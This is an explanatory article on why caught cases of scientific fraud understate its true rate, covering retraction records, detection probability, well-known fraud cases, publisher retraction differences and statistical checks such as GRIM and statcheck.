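# What detected scientific fraud reveals about undetected deception rates

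## Why does the number of caught frauds not give the rate of fraud?

Scientific fraud is the invention, distortion or theft of research results by the people who report them. Nobody knows how common it is, and two people who have studied it for years disagree by a factor of five or more. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who left her job to search published papers for faked images, thinks the share of fraudulent papers is "probably in the five to ten percent range", as she said in the Einstein Foundation's podcast interview *How dangerous is fraud in science, Elisabeth Bik?*. Daniele Fanelli, who studies how science works, called one percent "a plausible ball-park figure" for falsified or plagiarised studies in an email to ScienceNordic for *Is scientific misconduct a bigger problem than we think?*. In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis*, Fanelli (2018) put the share of scientists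 who admit to faking data at 1 to 2 percent and argued that the affected share of the literature, though unknown, is probably smaller.

Bik and Fanelli draw different conclusions from the same scan. Bik checked about 20,000 biomedical papers by eye and found duplicated images in 4 percent. Roughly a third of those looked manipulated, which puts probable misconduct at "one point something percent" of papers. Fanelli reads the scan as showing a rate of 1 to 2 percent, and he also reads audits and surveys as showing low rates. Bik scales the figure up because she can't detect fraud by someone who moves the sample slightly under the microscope or is good with Photoshop, and she can hardly check bar graphs at all. "I only find what we call the dumb fraudsters," she told the Einstein Foundation. She and Fanelli disagree about how much fraud goes unseen, so finding more visible cases would not settle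 the question.

### What the record holds

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record is no longer accurate. Plagiarism is taking other people's ideas or words without credit. It wrongs the original author, but Fanelli (2009) points out in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* that it does not distort scientific knowledge. Most attempts to estimate hidden fraud concern invented or altered data.

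The definition of misconduct excludes honest error. Under the federal rule that the Office of Research Integrity (2025) applies, a finding requires evidence that misconduct is more likely than not. Sloppiness alone does not count as recklessness, because guidance from the Office of Research Integrity (2026) requires indifference to a known risk, beyond a mere departure from accepted practice. A photograph that appears twice in a paper is therefore only an anomaly at first. A reader may suspect fraud, but the author may have picked the wrong file by mistake. The duplication becomes established fraud once an investigation has examined the evidence and reached a finding about what the author knew or intended.

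Most counts of fraud rely on retractions. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Journals issue them for honest mistakes as well as for misconduct. They retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, according to Marketplace's *Academic journals have a fraud problem* (2025). The largest public list is the Retraction Watch Database, which the news site Retraction Watch launched in 2015. It now has more than 64,000 entries, according to Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, though some are corrections, warnings or reinstated papers. Misconduct and other ethical violations account for 60 percent of retractions.

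Many cases begin with a sleuth, someone (often an unpaid volunteer) who searches published papers for signs of fraud or error. Sleuths commonly post their concerns on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on individual papers. Some of what they find comes from paper mills, which Richardson and colleagues describe as businesses that sell mass-produced, low-quality and fabricated research. Buyers typically pay for a place on the author list. When about 55,000 papers had been retracted, scientists and companies that screen the literature told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that several hundred thousand fakes might still be in circulation.

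### From a recorded rate to a true one

A simple relation connects the record to the truth:

recorded rate = prevalence × detection probability + false accusations

Prevalence is the share of all papers that are fraudulent, caught or not. Detection probability is the chance that a fraudulent paper is recorded as fraudulent. The last term is the share of all papers that are sound but recorded as fraudulent.

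Suppose 20 of every 10,000 papers, or 0.2 percent, are recorded as fraudulent, and all 20 really are. If half of all frauds are caught, there were 40, and the prevalence is 0.4 percent. If one in a hundred is caught, there were 2,000, and the prevalence is 20 percent. The record is the same in both cases. Experts' guesses about the prevalence of fraud therefore imply detection rates. With 20 recorded cases, Fanelli's guess of one percent implies that a fifth of frauds are caught, and Bik's guess of five to ten percent implies that 2 to 4 percent are.

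The record does give a minimum rate of fraud. Even if every fraud was caught, the 20 cases in the example put the rate at 0.2 percent. That minimum assumes all 20 cases were fraud, and if five were honest mistakes, it would drop to 0.15 percent. The record gives no maximum, because it doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 papers are fraudulent.

People have nonetheless used such counts to set an upper limit on the rate of fraud. Fanelli describes how a 0.02 percent rate of retraction for misconduct in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, led to speculation that between 0.02 and 0.2 percent of the literature is fraudulent. The upper figure assumes that journals catch at least one fraud in ten, but a count of retractions cannot support that assumption.

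An institution that records no fraud may have none, but the count is equally consistent with fraud that nobody reports. *How much misconduct should there be in research?* (Munafò, 2025) cites a national committee's review in which about 40 percent of UK research institutions reported receiving no misconduct allegations in a given year between 2019 and 2022. Munafò finds underreporting the more plausible explanation. Institutions may dismiss complaints as vexatious and leave them out of the total, the complaints procedure may be hard to find, and staff may fear for their jobs. A small institution may also have no cases in a particular year by chance. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, made a similar point to Bradford with an analogy from cancer screening. Where doctors do not screen, they see the occasional late-stage case and the disease seems rare.

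### How many flags are correct

When someone screens papers in bulk, false accusations can make up the largest part of the cases counted as fraud.

Two numbers describe how well a check works. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent papers that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound papers that it leaves unflagged. The chance that a flagged paper is fraudulent, called the positive predictive value, depends on both numbers and on how common fraud is among the papers checked. The table shows the results of applying a hypothetical check with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity to 10,000 papers.

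| True prevalence | Fraudulent papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 875 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% |

If one paper in a hundred is fraudulent, about six in seven flagged papers are sound, even with a fairly good check. The total number of flags is also a poor guide to prevalence. A literature with no fraud still produces 500 flags, and one with one percent fraud produces only 75 more.

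An analyst who knows both properties of the check can correct for this:

prevalence = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For 875 flags, that gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 5 percent, which is the correct prevalence. But small errors in specificity change the estimate a great deal. If the check actually passes 93 percent of sound papers rather than 95, the same 875 flags imply a prevalence of 2.4 percent.

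Bik's scan has no measured false-positive or false-negative rate. Readers asked her for both, she says in Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026), but there was no gold standard to test her eye against. She and her two coauthors worried more about accusing a sound paper than about missing a bad one. That priority favours specificity over sensitivity, so her count is more useful as a minimum than as an estimate.

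### Papers, people and years

Published rates of fraud also count different things. Fanelli gathered several of them. The US government confirmed one case per 100,000 scientists, or one per 10,000 by another count. Misconduct led to the retraction of 0.02 percent of papers, as already mentioned. Of 800 manuscripts submitted to *The Journal of Cell Biology*, eight, or 1 percent, had improperly manipulated images. Routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration found 2 percent of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. COPE, a body that advises journal editors, lists these rates together as results on how often misconduct is detected. The highest is 2,000 times the lowest, partly because some rates count scientists and others count published papers, submitted manuscripts or audited investigators.

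Converting the share of scientists who cheat into the share of papers that are fraudulent requires information that neither rate contains, such as how many papers each cheat fakes. If 1,000 scientists each put their name to 50 papers over a career, with five authors on every paper, they produce 10,000 papers. Suppose 20 of them, or 2 percent, cheat at some point. The share of fraudulent papers is 0.2 percent if each cheat fakes a single paper, and 10 percent if each fakes everything they publish and no two of them write together. The same 2 percent of scientists is therefore compatible with both Fanelli's and Bik's guesses about papers. Fraud can also be counted by year. If each cheat fakes one paper in a 30-year career, the whole group averages fewer than one fraud a year.

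A 2024 dispute shows how easily different measures of fraud are confused. James Heathers, a sleuth and psychology researcher, averaged 12 studies covering about 75,000 papers and concluded that one paper in seven may be at least partly fake, though he called the work "wildly nonsystematic". He explained in Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake* (2024) that he wanted to replace the often-repeated figure that 2 percent of scientists admit to having faked or altered data, which rests on surveys from 2005 or earlier. His complaint about its age is fair. But as Pesquisa FAPESP's *Divergent calculations* observed, his number cannot update that figure, because his studies looked for problems of any kind in papers, while the older surveys asked people whether they had distorted data. Fanelli also objected that a paper with a problem is not necessarily fake, and that the 12 studies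 measured different phenomena.

Different time windows also make surveys hard to compare. The 2 percent refers to scientists who have ever committed fraud, whereas a Dutch survey found that 8 percent admitted to it within about three years. The share over a whole career must be at least as large as the share over three years, so the two surveys cannot be measuring the same behaviour in the same population.

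### The dark figure

Criminologists call crimes that never reach the official record the "dark figure". Hesselmann, Wienefoet and Reinhart (2014) applied this idea to science in *Measuring Scientific Misconduct*. They describe a retraction count as the combined result of four processes: someone commits misconduct; someone detects it, which includes raising the allegation and investigating it; a journal decides to retract, which they compare to sentencing; and a database records it as a retraction.

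Frauds that someone notices can still drop out of the count at each later stage. Many researchers who witness misconduct do not report it. Journals handle allegations inconsistently, and have left some papers neither retracted nor corrected even after the Office of Research Integrity had found misconduct. Databases label retractions in different ways or miss them, so the total varies with the search term. If a fraud has an even chance of passing each of four stages (being noticed, reported, retracted and properly indexed), its chance of being counted is one in sixteen, and 20 recorded cases per 10,000 papers would mean a prevalence of 3.2 percent.

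Bik's own list gives some idea of how often flagged papers are retracted. She flagged 782 papers and reported most of them to journals in 2015. By April 2026, she told Retraction Watch, journals had retracted 177, corrected 256 and attached an expression of concern (a published warning) to 42. Some 300 had none of these. Many of the 782 probably contained honest errors, for which a correction is the proper outcome, so the 23 percent retracted is not the rate at which journals retract fraudulent papers. Still, a count of retractions alone would have missed more than three quarters of the papers she had flagged.

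Some frauds are also more likely to be caught than others. *Is scientific misconduct increasing?* (Steen, 2013) compares retractions to speeding tickets, which depend on the car and the driver's age as well as the speed. Suppose that out of 1,000 frauds, 100 are clumsy and have a 50% chance of being caught, while 900 are careful and have a 1% chance. About 50 clumsy frauds and 9 careful ones would be caught. Someone who saw only those cases would conclude that most fraud is clumsy, and would badly overestimate how much of it is caught.

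Hesselmann and colleagues conclude that, because nobody knows these selection rules, both the size and the direction of the resulting bias are unknown and analyses of retractions are "mostly meaningless". They would prioritize qualitative research on how detection and punishment work over further counting. Their argument is hard to rebut for comparisons between countries, fields or decades, since a difference in retractions may reflect a difference in policing. But it is too strong for the overall level of fraud. If the recorded cases are genuine, we know the direction of the error, because the true number is higher. Estimating how much higher requires some information about detection from outside the record.

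Researchers can estimate how much fraud goes undetected in several ways. They can measure the sensitivity of a statistical test for published numbers by running it on data they have faked themselves. They can check every paper in a defined group, so that detection doesn't depend on whether someone happened to look, although fraud that leaves no trace still escapes. Anonymous surveys avoid the need for detection but rely on respondents to be candid. The delay between publication and retraction suggests roughly how many recent frauds have yet to surface. Software trained on exposed fakes can search millions of papers for similar ones, but it may find only fakes of that kind. If two sleuths search the same papers independently and one finds half of the cases on the other's list, that sleuth has probably found about half of all cases, provided that every case is equally easy to spot. Occasionally,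 a scandal brings sudden scrutiny to papers that had looked clean for years, which shows how much the ordinary level of attention had missed.

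## Which frauds get caught, and how?

Before a journal can retract a faked paper, the fraud has to leave a trace, such as an impossible average or a copied block of data. Someone with the skill to recognise the trace, and a reason to look, has to find it. That person has to report it, even if the suspect is their boss, and an institution has to investigate. Some of the most famous cases stalled for years at one of these steps, or at the journal.

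### Colleagues who handled the data

Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, was a star of his field. Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* describes his method. Stapel and a colleague or student would agree on a hypothesis and design an experiment, and Stapel would offer to collect the data through contacts at other institutions. Several weeks later he handed over a file of made-up data. The effects were large, few values were missing and the hypotheses rarely failed. Colleagues praised his work as too good to be true.

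In late August 2011, three young researchers told the head of their department that they did not trust the data of their supervisor, Diederik Stapel. The head went to the university's rector, Philip Eijlander, who gave his own account in Univers' *Rector Eijlander about the Stapel affair*. Eijlander asked Stapel to drive him to the school where Stapel had run a study and introduce him to the respondents. Stapel called in sick, and a few days later he confessed. University committees established fraud in 55 publications and found indications of it in 11 older ones, the first from 1996, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). The earliest paper with confirmed fraud dates from 2004, Univers' *Levelt* (2012) reported, so Stapel went at least seven years without being exposed.

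The committee at Tilburg learned that at least two groups had raised questions about Stapel's work before the three juniors did, and that nobody had followed them up. Scientific American's *Reluctance to Act on Suspicions about Fellow Scientists* describes a professor who grew suspicious because he had never seen a Stapel study fail. He proposed a joint project to get a closer look, and found inconsistencies in the data that confirmed his suspicion. Skilled people had seen evidence of the fraud, but either they did not report it or nobody in authority acted.

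In a recent case at Radboud University, also in the Netherlands, data manipulation might have gone unnoticed if the researcher had not first been caught for invoice fraud. The university dismissed him, an associate professor, for that fraud in 2025, according to Vox's *Article with manipulated data by dismissed psychologist retracted*. Colleagues raised concerns about how he handled data only after he had gone, Vox's *Former Radboud University scientist manipulated data; the university launches additional investigation* reported, and his files turned out to contain many duplicates. After a complaint in June 2025, a university committee confirmed that he had manipulated data, and the *Journal of Business Research* retracted the article.

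Op4G, a market research company that sold survey responses to scientists, also came to attention because money was involved. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging that the company had sold bogus data between 2014 and 2023. Retraction Watch reported that a psychologist at Northwestern University, who had used the firm for over a decade, learned of the indictment from the press release and scrapped the data he was about to publish.

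### Outsiders who saw only the published numbers

When the Dirk Smeesters case broke, the magazine Discover observed that insiders had exposed psychology's three big fraud cases before 2012. An outsider caught Smeesters, who worked at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had started with only the averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) in published papers.

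Simonsohn (2012) describes that case in *Just post it*, along with the case of another psychologist, Lawrence Sanna. Sanna had reported that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, volunteers stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ground level, and poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The average amounts for the stage and the pit differed by about 115 percent, but the standard deviations differed by only 2 percent. Standard deviations in real samples vary more than that. When Simonsohn simulated the paper's three experiments 100,000 times, only 15 runs gave standard deviations as similar as Sanna's. In Smeesters' paper the averages were too similar, and 21 of 100,000 simulations gave averages as similar as his.

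Simonsohn then checked other papers by the same people, wrote to them privately and asked for their raw data, which contained more oddities. In one Smeesters study, volunteers who offered more for one T-shirt tended to offer less for a nearly identical one, with a correlation of −0.67. When Simonsohn asked new volunteers the same question, the correlation was 0.80.

Smeesters and Sanna both resigned. According to Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, Smeesters admitted leaving out data to get a significant result and said the originals were lost when a home computer failed. The Erasmus committee had no confidence in the scientific integrity of the studies, according to Akst, in *Misconduct Shakeup*. Crone and Green report five retractions for Sanna and infer that he was likely responsible, which is weaker than a finding of fraud.

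Some of the evidence in these cases had been in print for almost a decade before anyone examined it. The papers that first caught Simonsohn's eye had appeared in 2011, but he found the same anomaly, in a far more extreme form, in a paper that Sanna had published in 2003. Simonsohn also mentions a third case, in which he considers fraud almost certain. He could not pursue it because he could not get the raw data, so it never became a recorded case. When he asked authors for data, the most common answer was that the files no longer existed.

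Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, survived a public accusation for more than a decade. In 2000 Peter Kranke and two colleagues wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that the data in 47 of his papers on an anti-nausea drug were "incredibly nice", because side effects were almost always identical in every group of patients. The journal printed the letter beside a denial from Fujii and then published 11 more of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012). One of the three also wrote to drug regulators in the United States and Japan and to the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, but got either no reply or a cursory one. Fujii mostly moved to journals on eye surgery and on ear, nose and throat medicine, where fewer readers would know of the accusation, according to Nautilus'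 *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught*.

The case restarted in 2011, when Fujii sent a Canadian journal a manuscript that seemed to contain plagiarism. Editors contacted the hospital where he claimed to have done the study and learned that the data were fabricated. His university dismissed him in February 2012, officially because eight of nine studies had no ethics approval. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, then published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, showing that the patient groups were too alike to have been randomly allocated. That summer an inquiry by the Japanese society concluded that Fujii had faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011 (Dyer, 2012, *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*). Only three of the 212 papers it examined contained clearly reliable data.

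Carlisle's evidence was stronger than Kranke's but supported the same conclusion. The editors had changed more than the evidence had. Two other anaesthetists had just been caught in large frauds, and the editor who challenged Carlisle to do the analysis had published six papers by one of them.

### When the institution or the journal does not act

Nicolas Guéguen, a professor of marketing in France, published field experiments on questions such as whether a larger bust helps women hitchhikers get a lift. James Heathers and the sleuth Nick Brown began checking his work in 2015. They spent a year and a half trying to get answers from him, and in 2017 they released a 50-page report on ten of his papers. His university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. That same year, a review commissioned by a psychology journal recommended retracting two of his articles, but the journal's editors retracted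 neither.

One of the ten papers claimed that men see more "sexual intent" in women who wear red. Four of the eight pairs of averages and standard deviations in its main table were impossible for the number of people in the study. Anyone could have verified this in 2017, but the journal didn't do so until 2022, after setting up an integrity committee (Retraction Watch, *Paper about “sexual intent” of women wearing red retracted*, 2022). Heathers told the site that such outcomes depend entirely on whether the people running a journal care about research integrity. A different journal retracted five more Guéguen papers in February 2025, all at least 15 years old, which brought his total to at least nine. Brown told Retraction Watch he thinks the problems affect dozens of papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more" (*Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted*, 2025).

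Nobody has established that Guéguen committed fraud. In *Any research object with a strong and obvious series of inconsistencies*, Brown and Heathers (2019) objected when an integrity officer described their report as an allegation of fraud, because they had only documented inconsistencies. Guéguen's nine retractions therefore belong in a count of unreliable papers, not proven frauds.

Universities have reasons to avoid reaching a finding. In Mare's *Fraud experts*, an expert named Hagenaars says some universities have kept fraud cases quiet, partly to protect innocent co-authors but mainly because they feared damage to their reputation.

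Journals can also adopt broader retraction rules long after a fraud has ended. Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist whose misconduct came to light in 2010, had nearly 90 retractions by early 2012, 184 by July 2023 and 240 by August 2026, the most of anyone on Retraction Watch's list. One journal, *Intensive Care Medicine*, retracted nine of his papers in 2011 but left others in place because it could not confirm the allegations. A university later recommended retracting every paper for which Boldt was the responsible author, even where nothing pointed to falsification. The journal then retracted 15 more within a few months of 2023, one of them from 1988, as Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023) describes. These retractions resulted from the broader rule rather than any new fraud, and some of the papers may be sound.

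### What a caught case proves

Even a single exposed fraud is good evidence that a particular way of cheating works, however unusual the person who committed it. Stapel's case shows that a professor can give his own students invented data, and that they can unknowingly build doctoral theses on it. Fujii's shows that a doctor can invent dozens of clinical trials.

Each published fake also got past editors, and usually past expert reviewers. Univers' opinion piece *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”* gives several reasons why reviewers overlook fraud. Fraud is extremely rare, so they do not consider it; each reviewer sees only isolated papers by the same author; and cheats usually predict plausible results. The first reason assumes that fraud is rare, though it would also work if reviewers only believed so. The point about isolated papers has better support. Simonsohn's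 test gave only weak evidence against each of Sanna's three experiments, with chances between 1 and 5 percent that random sampling would produce such similar standard deviations. For the three together, the chance was 0.015 percent.

A caught case also shows how long a fraud can go undetected. Fujii published fabricated papers for about 18 years. In another recent case, nearly 20 years after a study of menopausal women was published, an author told a journal that it had never taken place. Averaging these durations would not give the usual lifetime of a fraud, because the average would leave out any fraud that has lasted longer and is still undiscovered.

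### Why exposed cheats look so prolific

Stapel has 58 retractions, Fujii 172 and Boldt 240. Because someone who fakes many papers has many chances of getting caught, these cases don't show that people who fake data usually do it dozens of times.

Suppose each fake paper has a 2 percent chance of leading to its author's exposure. Someone who fakes one paper then runs a 2 percent risk. For someone who fakes *n* papers, the risk is

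chance of exposure = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each faked paper has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing its author, someone who fakes fifty has about a 64 percent chance of being exposed. Among 1,000 cheats, of whom 900 faked one paper each and 100 faked fifty each, an average of 18 one-time cheats and 64 serial cheats would be exposed. Serial cheats would make up 10 percent of all cheats but 78 percent of those exposed. Exposed cheats would have faked an average of 39 papers each, compared with about six for all cheats.

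After exposing a cheat, investigators often examine the person's other papers, as they did with Stapel and Fujii, and this also distorts the count of papers. If they find every fake by each exposed cheat, the record in this example will include about 3,200 of the 5,900 fake papers, or 54 percent, even though 918 of the 1,000 cheats remain unexposed. A detection rate for papers therefore can't be used as a detection rate for people.

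The formula assumes that each fake has the same independent chance of being caught, but real cases depart from this in both directions. Many fakes by one person can form a pattern that no single paper would reveal, as Kranke found with Fujii, so the risk may rise faster than the formula implies. But success also protects people, because colleagues rarely suspect scientists they respect, as Crone and Green point out. Stapel's standing made it easier for him to keep the data collection to himself.

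Retraction counts don't show how many papers a typical cheat fakes, so they don't contradict the idea that exposed cheats are mostly prolific. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, identified about 148,500 people with retracted papers. About 89 percent of them had only one, and just 13 people had fifty or more. But these totals include innocent co-authors and people who retracted a paper over an honest mistake. A cheat with one retraction may also have other fakes that nobody has checked.

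### Blatant fakes and careful ones

Clumsy frauds make up a larger share of detected cases than of all frauds, which can bias an estimate of the total. Suppose that 10,000 papers include 100 clumsy fakes, of which 30 percent are caught, and 400 careful ones, of which 1 percent are caught. Then 30 clumsy fakes and 4 careful ones are caught, so clumsy fakes make up 88 percent of detected cases but only 20 percent of all fakes.

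There are 500 fakes, but an analyst who knew only that checkers catch 30 percent of blatant ones, and assumed that rate applied to all fakes, would divide the 34 recorded cases by 0.3 and estimate 113.

Trends are also hard to interpret, because the number of caught cases can change while the amount of fraud stays the same. If half of the people behind the blatant fakes learned to be careful, the number of caught cases would fall from 34 to about 20. If new software doubled the detection of blatant fakes, the number would instead rise to 64.

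These percentages are invented, but cheats respond to what they learn about detection. Steven Shafer, the editor of *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, rejected a manuscript in 2012 after a statistical check convinced him that it was fraudulent. He then discovered that the authors had submitted it to another journal. "Same paper, different data!" he told Nautilus. Simonsohn argues that faking data undetectably takes a good understanding of both how real measurements behave and how much they vary by chance. People with that understanding would be the least likely to appear in a collection of cases like his.

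### How much depends on the publisher

Even when the evidence is similar, the outcome depends on who published the paper. Oppenlaender compared 46,087 retractions at ten publishers, covering papers and notices from 1997 to early 2026. The table gives each publisher's retraction rate, its median delay from publication to retraction, and the reason it cited most often. "Third party" means someone other than the authors was involved, such as a paper mill.

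| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay (days) | Most common reason (share of retractions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 | Doubtful results or conclusions (92%) |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 | Third party (96%) |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 | Concerns about data (35%) |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 | Misconduct (44%) |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 | Doubtful results or conclusions (38%) |
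| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 | Doubtful results or conclusions (27%) |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 | Third party (33%) |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 | Compromised peer review (98%) |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 | Compromised peer review (45%) |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 | Third party (22%) |

Hindawi's retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's. Fraud may well be more common in some publishers' journals than in others', but much of this gap reflects a mass clean-up that followed Hindawi's sale to Wiley. The delay between publication and retraction ranges from six weeks at IEEE to more than four years at PLoS. IEEE, an engineering society, announced in 2019 that it would search for bad papers itself, and it made 99 percent of its retractions within a year of publication. A fraud like Stapel's, which took years to surface, would hardly show up in such a record.

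The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, has the strangest record. Of its 354 retractions, 347 came in a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted the proceedings of two conferences over compromised peer review. With those included, its overall rate looks ordinary. Without them, it has seven retractions in some 626,000 publications, or about 0.1 per 10,000, roughly a thirty-fifth of Elsevier's rate. ACM's digital library opened in 1997, and its first recorded retraction dates from 2020. Seven of the ten most common reasons for retraction elsewhere, including misconduct, plagiarism and duplicated images, never appear in its record.

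Oppenlaender favours the explanation that ACM sets a higher bar for acting. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", whereas COPE's guidelines require clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. Oppenlaender doubts that ACM simply publishes less fraud, because it draws on many of the same authors as other publishers in computing, and they work under the same pressure to publish. ACM may also be worse at finding fraud, since it seems to wait for problems to come to its attention while IEEE looks for them. Oppenlaender thinks this can't be the whole explanation, because even a passive publisher should have come across some plagiarism in more than two decades.

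Oppenlaender concedes that retraction records alone cannot settle the matter. Plagiarism is among the easiest kinds of misconduct to prove, because anyone can compare the two texts, so even a publisher with a very high bar should have retracted a few plagiarised papers. The comparison with IEEE is also weaker than it looks, since 9,526 of IEEE's notices give little or no reason for the retraction. And some of ACM's missing cases may be in the private archive where ACM puts works it removes from its library. Outsiders cannot see which works are there or why.

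ACM could help separate these explanations by publishing figures on the complaints it receives about its papers and how it resolves them. If it receives few complaints, weak detection becomes more plausible. If it receives many well-supported complaints and rejects most of them, the high bar is probably responsible. To find out whether its authors cheat less, someone would have to run the same checks on random samples of ACM and IEEE papers.

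## What can statistical checks on published results detect?

Simonsohn needed simulations and raw data to build his cases. Other checks need only a calculator, or a program that extracts numbers from thousands of papers. Two of them flag about half of the psychology papers that report suitable numbers, and another flags a quarter of medical trials. Many of those flags come from ordinary mistakes, and some of the checks would have missed most of the data Stapel invented.

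### Averages that cannot exist

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check on averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. Every answer is a whole number, so the total is also a whole number, and the average is that total divided by 28. A total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so a paper that reports 5.19 contains an error of some kind.

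With *N* people, there are *N* possible averages between one whole number and the next. Two decimal places allow 100 different endings, so when *N* is below 100 some endings can never occur. If someone types in an average at random, the chance that it fails the test is about

1 − *N*/100

The chance of catching a false average is 72 percent for 28 people, 20 percent for 80, and zero for 100 or more. A paper with several false averages is easier to catch. With 75 people, a single false average has a 75 percent chance of passing, but six have only an 18 percent chance of all passing. Questionnaires that average several questions are harder to check, because the number of questions multiplies the number of possible averages. With five questions and 25 people, every two-decimal ending is possible.

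Someone who invents the individual answers will always pass GRIM, because the software calculates a possible average by adding up the invented whole numbers and dividing by the number of invented people. Stapel gave his colleagues complete data files, and averages they calculated correctly from them would have passed. The test is better suited to catching people who change a number after the analysis. Brown and Heathers made up an example in which a researcher has averages of 4.79 and 4.27, too close together to count as a finding. The researcher adds 0.40 to the first and subtracts 0.40 from the second, which produces a publishable difference and two impossible averages. The 4.27 in Brown and Heathers' example was already impossible for the 27 people in that group, which shows how easily an innocent mistake fails the test.

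Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had numbers they could test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average. They requested the data for the 21 more serious cases and could check nine. All nine contained at least one real reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections. Brown and Heathers describe none of the nine as fabricated. Some authors had dropped participants from the analysis but not from the reported total. One had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, and another had copied the wrong numbers into a table. In one article, Brown and Heathers had caused part of the apparent problem themselves by mistaking an average of several questions for a single question.

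The other 12 authors never supplied usable data. Five refused, two of them in identical words. Anyone who had faked results would probably be in this group, so the nine innocent explanations don't show that the other 12 were honest. But refusing is weak evidence of guilt, because in an earlier study that Brown and Heathers cite, 73 percent of 141 authors had not shared their data after six months.

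Other numbers in the paper can help distinguish a typing error from fabrication. If an author mistypes an average, the statistical test result reported with it still reflects the true value, so the two don't match. If the test result is exactly consistent with an impossible average, someone may have calculated the result from that average rather than from data.

GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya proposed in 2016, extends the idea to standard deviations. When all the answers are whole numbers, the sum of their squares is also whole, and it is odd whenever their total is odd. If 28 answers add up to 145, the standard deviation can be 1.33 or 1.36 but never 1.34 or 1.35. Crone (2025) reports in a master's thesis, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, that the test usually works only for groups of 5 to 99 people. SPRITE, which Heathers and colleagues released in 2018, uses a computer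 to search for sets of answers that would produce the published average and standard deviation for a given sample size. If it finds none, the published figures are wrong. If every set it finds is bizarre, a reader has a reason to ask for the data.

### Results that do not match their own p-values

Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as three numbers. The test statistic measures how strongly the data depart from what chance would produce. The degrees of freedom reflect the amount of data. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it.

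A program called statcheck automatically checks whether reported p-values match their test statistics. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found usable results in 16,695 of them. Of those articles, 49.6 percent contained at least one p-value that did not match its test, and 12.9 percent contained a discrepancy serious enough to change whether a result counted as significant. The rates for individual results were much lower, with 9.7 percent inconsistent and 1.4 percent seriously so. An article had about 15 results on average, so even a fairly careful author had many chances to make a mistake.

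Serious errors were more common among results reported as significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a bias towards significant findings. Researchers may check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one, which could produce such a bias without fraud.

In 2016 researchers began to post automated statcheck reports on PubPeer, and a dispute broke out over their accuracy. Thomas Schmidt, a German psychologist, received reports on two of his papers. In one, statcheck had flagged 18 of the 86 results it found. Schmidt (2016) writes in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In the other paper, statcheck found one real mistake and raised 16 false alarms.

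The false alarms arose mainly because Schmidt had corrected his p-values. Researchers who run many tests, or whose data violate an assumption of the test, often raise the p-value to compensate. Many still print the original degrees of freedom, as is customary. Statcheck recalculates the p-value without the correction, so it reports a mismatch for these papers and finds no error in a paper that wrongly omits the correction.

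Nuijten and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness but considered it minor, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6 percent of about 800 papers on his own computer, though he concedes that they are not a representative sample. His better argument drew on the 49 articles in which Nuijten and colleagues had compared statcheck with a manual check. Two of them used a correction that supposedly appeared in only 0.03 percent of the literature, and the odds of that were about one in 10,000.

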